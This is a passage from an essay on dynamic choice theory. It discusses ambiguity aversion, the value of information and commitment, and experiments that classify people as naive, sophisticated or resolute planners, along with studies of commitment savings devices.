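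Now suppose someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives whatever yellow pays. If not, the agent chooses between betting on red and betting on black. With yellow ruled out, the chance of red ranges from one-third, if all 60 unknown balls are black, to certainty, if none are. The chance of black ranges from two-thirds to zero. The agent values each bet by the mixture least favourable to it, so red is worth 33.3 and black is worth nothing. The agent therefore bets on red, whatever yellow would have paid.

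If yellow pays nothing, this is what the agent planned to do. If yellow pays $100, it planned to bet on black, so its later choice turns a plan worth 66.7 into one worth 33.3. It would pay up to $33.33 to place its bet before the announcement. Siniscalchi also offers the agent a safe option at the start, which in this version pays $50 on red or black and $100 on yellow, and is worth 50. A sophisticated agent takes it, although it would rather wait for the announcement and then bet on black.

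Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the announcement makes the odds less certain. Before it, a bet on "black or yellow" has exactly a two-in-three chance of winning. Once yellow is ruled out, black's chance of winning is unknown. An agent that prefers known odds therefore has a reason to change its mind, even though it has learned something true about the ball.

### Does this discredit ambiguity aversion?

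Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that if we accept Ellsberg's choices as rational, we also have to accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or being swayed by irrelevant sunk costs. It may be hard to avoid both faults. An agent could stop avoiding information by letting the lost yellow prize count in favour of black, as Mark Machina's rule would, but then its choice would depend on money it can no longer win.

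Siniscalchi replies that a sophisticated agent can refuse information without disliking it, because it faces a trade-off between information and commitment. If it chooses before hearing anything, its later self cannot change the choice. In a numerical version of Siniscalchi's example, an agent wins $100 if it correctly guesses whether a hidden card is red or black, and a scanner can report the colour before it guesses. There is a 5% chance that the card is red and the scanner reports black, and a 5% chance of the reverse. The scanner is correct in the other 90% of cases, but the agent has no idea how that 90% divides between red and black cards.

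Without the scanner, either guess is worth 5, because in the worst case nearly all the probability lies with the other colour. If the agent could bind itself to follow the report, it would win 90% of the time, so that plan is worth 90. If the agent is instead free to choose after a report of red, its worst case for guessing red is that the 90% of reports that are correct are all for black cards, so this report must be wrong. In the worst case for guessing black, there is still about a 5% chance that the card is black, so the agent guesses black. It will go against the report whichever colour is reported and win only when the scanner is wrong, so the information is worth 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 90 − 5 = 85.

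Here the agent still accepts the information, but Siniscalchi notes that in other problems the loss of commitment is serious enough to make refusal sensible. This makes the decision about whether to listen understandable, but an agent that then bets against a scanner it knows to be right nine times in ten seems to be making a mistake. The example counts at least as much against updating each possible probability separately and going by the worst as it does in favour of refusing information.

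Refusing to look is easier to defend when the agent needs uncertainty for some purpose. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, someone who tosses a coin to be fair to two people must decide who gets the prize on heads before she sees how the coin has landed, because otherwise she would be picking the winner herself.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, objects to how theorists test for inconsistency. They compare the agent's initial ranking of bets with its preferences at the nodes of a tree they have drawn themselves. But when the agent first ranks the bets, it may not expect the announcement in that tree. It might think it will either hear whether the ball is yellow or hear nothing. If it hears nothing, it will still prefer "black or yellow", and if it hears that yellow is ruled out, it will prefer red. Hill's condition requires the agent to prefer a bet now if it would prefer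 it in every contingency it envisages. Here the agent's preference differs between contingencies, so either initial preference is consistent. Hill proves that agents can depart from expected utility, ignore what can no longer happen and still meet this condition.

A critic can tell the agent what the announcement will be. Hill answers that a consistent agent who knows this will not have Ellsberg's preferences. As in Sarin and Wakker's theorem, the agent's set of probabilities must then include every combination of its probabilities for the announcement and its probabilities after it. This can conflict with what the agent knows about the urn. Suppose that the agent allows yellow a chance of either 0 or ½, and allows red a chance of either ⅓ or ⅔ once yellow is ruled out. One combination gives red an overall chance of ½ × ⅓ = ⅙, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. To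 keep red at exactly one-third, it would need a single probability for yellow and another for red after the announcement, which would remove all the ambiguity.

The same feature shapes Hill's account of refusing information. Hill describes an investor who knows that a new drug has a one in three chance of performing regularly, but not how the remaining probability divides between good and bad performance. She expects to learn whether its performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. She accepts if she will learn both, but may refuse if the offer replaces what she expected to learn. Hill concludes that agents who are consistent in this sense turn down information only when accepting it means losing other information, so the information they refuse is not really free.

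When the investor may refuse, however, agreeing to listen changes her probability for regular performance from exactly one-third to a range from 2/15 to 4/5. If she can choose between an asset that pays $10 million on regular performance and one that pays the same on good performance, her best choice is worth about $3.3 million if she declines to listen and $1.3 million if she agrees. Hill compares this with insurance, where the chance of damage can depend on whether the owner has bought a policy. But insured owners may take less care of their property, whereas the investor's decision to listen does not affect the drug.

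## What people do when their plans are tested

So far, every agent has been naive, sophisticated or resolute by assumption. Economists and psychologists have also studied how real people choose.

### Observing a plan

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, explain why it is hard to ask people for a plan and then test whether they follow it. If the answer has no consequences, people have no incentive to report their plans honestly, and the question may suggest to them that they ought to have a plan. If the experimenter makes them do what they said, they are precommitted and have no later choice to compare with the plan. Observing only their actions doesn't help, because those actions don't show whether they abandoned an earlier plan. Some people may never have had a plan, although Hey notes that many theorists treat adopting and carrying out a plan as almost an axiom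 of rational behaviour.

Researchers have therefore used less direct methods. Some give different groups the same problem but have them choose at different points in it. Others record both an early and a late choice and pick at random which one counts. Still others infer each person's type from a long series of decisions.

### One gamble in five versions

Many people prefer £8 for certain to an 80% chance of £14, but prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. The second choice has the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four, so these preferences violate the independence axiom. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

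Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, split a problem of this kind into versions that differ by one principle at a time. They gave the versions to different groups, for real money. With the sums above, the versions would be:

| Version | What the subject chooses between | Principle linking it to the next version |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | £8 for certain, or an 80% chance of £14 | Separability |
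| Choice after a risk | The same, for those who survive a 75% risk of getting nothing | Timing independence |
| Choice before the risk | The same, but fixed in advance | Frame independence |
| Two-stage gambles | The two resulting gambles, described as finished wholes | Reduction |
| Single draw | A 25% chance of £8, or a 20% chance of £14 | – |

If people choose differently in the first and last versions, at least one of the four principles must fail. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden found that timing independence failed. People who had to decide before facing the risk chose differently from people who decided after surviving it.

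Timing independence is close to dynamic consistency in the usual sense, since a choice fixed in advance shows which plan someone would like to carry out. A group of only expected utility maximisers or resolute choosers would have passed the test. However, nobody in the experiment made both choices, so the result does not show who would have abandoned a plan. It also cannot distinguish naive from sophisticated choosers, who act alike when the only decision comes after the risk.

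*When Allais meets Ulysses* reports a later experiment in which the same people faced different versions of a gamble. How often they violated dynamic consistency and reduction depended on the size of the probabilities, so no single rate of inconsistency applies to all gambles.

Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked 40 students to bid for the right to play three problems involving risky choices. In one problem, the choice was between a 30% chance of £4 and a 24% chance of £12. On average, the students bid £4.51 when they could choose after the first risk, £3.92 when the problem had only one stage, and £2.42 when they had to fix their choice before the first risk. They also bid least for the version with the choice fixed in advance in the other two problems.

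An agent that foresees its own inconsistency should instead value fixing its choice at least as highly as staying free, because it could always fix the choice it was going to make anyway. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not know what they will want later, or may like to put decisions off. The bids are a rough measure, though. The better gamble in this problem pays only £2.88 on average, and in another problem the students bid £7.77 for a choice whose better gamble pays £2.40 on average.

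### Whether people count past risks

Mark Machina's agent counts the risks it has already borne, so it should be more willing to gamble after surviving one. In *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt and colleagues tested this with 377 people, using the choice between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. One group went straight to the choice. The others first had to pick either one or six squares on a screen without hitting a losing one, and their overall chance of surviving was 25% either way.

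| | People who made the choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 | 56% |
| One earlier risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six earlier risks | 46 | 52% |

These differences are no larger than chance would produce. The subjects were not expected utility maximisers, either. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to £8 for certain, while 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. If the survivors had chosen as they would have from the start, far more of them should have gambled. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed an increase of about ten percentage points, but probably not one of thirty. Only 4 of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned the past when they explained it.

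Other studies suggest that the past does matter when people have won or lost money. In *Changing Plans* (1999), Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer had people play one gamble and decide whether to play it again. Before the first round, the players said what they would do after a win and after a loss. Those who changed their minds after a win tended to refuse a second gamble they had planned to accept, while those who changed their minds after a loss tended to accept one they had planned to refuse. Random mistakes would not produce opposite shifts after wins and losses. Barkan and Busemeyer's explanation is that people judge the second gamble relative to their starting position when they plan, but relative to their new position once they have played the first.

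Cubitt and colleagues discuss a similar pattern in the television show *Deal or No Deal?*, where contestants' willingness to take risks varied with their earlier luck. They do not consider this a clean test of separability, because lucky and unlucky contestants also faced different prizes and offers. The survivors in their own experiment had escaped a loss but had not yet won anything, which may be why their past made no difference. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) used accumulator gambles designed to arouse feelings such as hope and fear, and its results also conflicted with the orthodox theory of dynamic choice.

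### Sorting people into types

To tell naive, sophisticated and resolute people apart, an experiment needs a choice before the risk as well as one after it. Hey and Lotito used trees like this:

```
Start
 ├─ down ──> 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1
 └─ up ────> 75%: nothing
             25%: choose
                   ├─ £30 for certain
                   └─ 80% chance of £50, otherwise nothing
```

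A person may at the start most want to go up and then gamble, but prefer the £30 at the second choice. A naive person with these preferences goes up and then takes the £30, getting £1 less than they would have by going down, however chance turns out. A sophisticated person foresees this and goes down. A resolute person goes up and gambles.

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, so their choices in one tree are not enough to identify their type. Hey and Lotito therefore had 50 students make decisions in twelve trees and bid for the right to play each one. They assumed that every student followed a rank-dependent theory like Lara Buchak's, with some random error, and worked out which type best fitted each student's 24 responses. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 who clearly departed from expected utility,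 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

Many of these classifications are uncertain. One student whom Hey and Lotito counted as naive had an estimated 63% chance of being naive and a 31% chance of being sophisticated. The incentives were also weak, because a decision affected a student's earnings only if that tree was drawn at random from the twelve and the student had made the highest of five bids for it. The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito. They suggest that having fifteen minutes to study and practise each set of four trees let students work out a strategy and see the advantage of keeping to it.

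Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task. In each of 27 problems, a subject divided €40 between left and right. Chance picked a side, and the subject divided the money on that side between left and right again. Chance then picked one of these two amounts as the payment. Suppose that left has a 60% chance every time. For one cautious person who overweights small chances, Hey and Panaccione calculate these choices:

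| Type | Puts on the left at first | Puts on the left again, if left comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | €25.55 | €12.78 |
| Resolute | €25.55 | €18.33 |
| Sophisticated | €20.00 | €10.00 |

The naive and resolute versions of this person start the same way, but the naive one later splits the remaining money evenly. Hey and Panaccione also allowed for people who treat each decision as if it were the last. They call these people "myopic", a word that other authors use for naive choice.

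Of the 71 subjects, 39 fitted the resolute pattern best, 16 the sophisticated, 9 the naive and 7 the myopic. The best pattern fitted significantly better than the others for only 36 subjects, of whom 61% were resolute and 17% sophisticated. The classification also depends on the assumed theory of how people value gambles. Someone who merely became bolder in the last round could look resolute, because the resolute person in the example also divides the money more unequally the second time.

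In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated this design with unknown probabilities. Subjects judged the chances from a screen of squares that kept changing between two colours. The study had separate categories for expected utility maximisers and for people who treat each decision as the last, but none for naive choosers as defined here.

| Study | Subjects | Resolute | Sophisticated | Naive | Each decision as the last | Expected utility |
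|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | 40% | 10% | 50% | – | – |
| Hey and Panaccione | 71 | 55% | 23% | 13% | 10% | – |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 58 | 36% | 2% | – | 5% | 57% |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 58 | 24% | 0% | – | 9% | 67% |

The figures from Caferra and colleagues deserve little weight. In their model, an expected utility maximiser is a special case of the resolute chooser, so the resolute model should fit everyone at least about as well as the expected utility model does. In their estimates, it fits many people far worse. Nearly a third of the paid subjects also have exactly the same four fitted values under the resolute model, which suggests that the fitting algorithm never moved from its starting point.

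Another difficulty with unknown probabilities is that a classification depends on how people revise their beliefs. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* also sorts people into resolute, naive and sophisticated types, and rejects standard Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects. Researchers who assume the wrong updating rule will predict the wrong later choice and may mistake a change of belief for a change of plan.

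Both studies of known risks found some people whose choices look resolute, but the share of people who are naive differs between them. Sophisticated choosers are a minority in both, at 10% and 23%, although economists usually assume sophistication when they model inconsistent people.

### Plans to work and to save

Studies of choice over time can record a plan without making it fully binding. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked 102 students at Berkeley to divide tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students did this once in advance and again when the first date arrived. They then had to carry out one of the two divisions, picked at random with a 10% chance of the early one and a 90% chance of the later one. This gave them a reason to answer honestly both times but left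 them mostly free to change their minds.

When the first date came, the students assigned about 9% less work to it than they had planned. In a companion study that used money instead of work, Augenblick and colleagues found very little inconsistency. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same general method, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer found that people favour the present on average, and that the type of reward explains much of the difference between studies. The gap between money and other rewards shrank when they corrected for selective reporting.

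Augenblick and colleagues also offered the students a precommitment that reversed the probabilities, so that the early division would probably count. When it was free, 59% chose it, and those who did had shown more bias towards the present. But only about one in ten would pay 25 cents for it. Either most of the students thought they had little to gain, or they did not expect to change their minds.

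Augenblick and Rabin (2019) tested this foresight by asking 100 people to predict how much work they would choose to do on a later day. Participants chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks when the work was to be done that same day than when it was set for any future date, but their predictions were close to what they had chosen for future dates. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people foresaw at most about a quarter of their bias, so most people in this setting were much closer to naive than to sophisticated.

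Inconsistent preferences can also have causes other than discounting. In Halevy's experiment in *Time Consistency*, about half of the people who changed their choices over time had stationary preferences, meaning that at any one time they did not treat the present as special. Their preferences had shifted with the calendar date. Asking people only once how they compare today with next week would not identify this group.

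Field experiments with savings involve higher stakes. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 current and former clients an account they could not draw on until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among all the clients offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. This comparison includes people who turned the account down, so the difference is not only due to keener savers choosing to join.

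The 28% figure does not clearly measure sophistication. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a bias towards the present were more likely to open an account, as the theory of precommitment predicts. But a client might also open one to keep money out of relatives' reach. The other 72% could have been naive, confident in their own resolve, or worried about needing the money in an emergency.

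Later experiments suggest that many people choose to bind themselves without a clear idea of what they will do. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let clients in the Philippines choose a savings plan and a penalty for breaking it, and 55% broke the plan and paid the penalty. These people foresaw that they might need help but misjudged how much. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members some contracts that rewarded them only if they went more often and others that rewarded them only if they went less often. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Few people can need help with both, so some demand for commitment must come from confusion or from a habit of accepting offers. Paying to restrict one's choices is therefore weaker evidence of sophistication than economists once thought.

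### Whether unaided resolve occurs

The share of people who choose in a given way does not determine whether people should choose that way. If half of a group chooses naively and ends up with £1 less whatever happens, that does not make naive choice rational. Nor would a majority of resolute choosers show that it is right to gamble after tails. Philosophers who think resolute choice is irrational can accept every result described here.

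The experiments matter more to the objection that Edward McClennen's resolute choice is impossible. One clear case of a person keeping to a plan after coming to prefer something else, with no penalty or outside force holding them to it, would refute it. The best candidates are the resolute subjects in the two studies of known risks. Nobody bound them, and their later choices fitted the values they gave to whole plans at the start better than the values calculated for the remaining options from their estimated preferences.

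Hey and his colleagues inferred these later preferences from a formula rather than observing them. A subject who gambled at the second choice may have wanted to gamble by then, perhaps because adopting the plan had changed what the subject wanted, or because the subject counted past risks as Machina's agent does. In *Are bygones bygones?*, people who had survived a risk were no keener to gamble than people who had faced none, which makes Machina's explanation less likely. This counts less against McClennen's account, because a resolute person departs from separability only after adopting a plan. Those subjects had a single decision to make and no particular reason to plan it, whereas Hey and Lotito's students had spent fifteen minutes on each set of trees.

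A better test would give some people time to form a plan, without binding them to it, and compare their later choices with those of people who reached the same node without a plan. If only the planners kept gambling, planning would probably be the cause. We still would not know whether they had acted against their preferences or changed them. In either case they could carry out their plan, though a sophisticated agent that ignored the effect of planning would have ruled it out.

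Hey and Panaccione suggest that if most people are resolute, governments may have less reason to intervene in decisions such as saving for old age. But their subjects had to keep to a plan for about a minute, with at most €40 at stake. The Berkeley students, who had to keep to their plans for longer and do real work, fell short on average.
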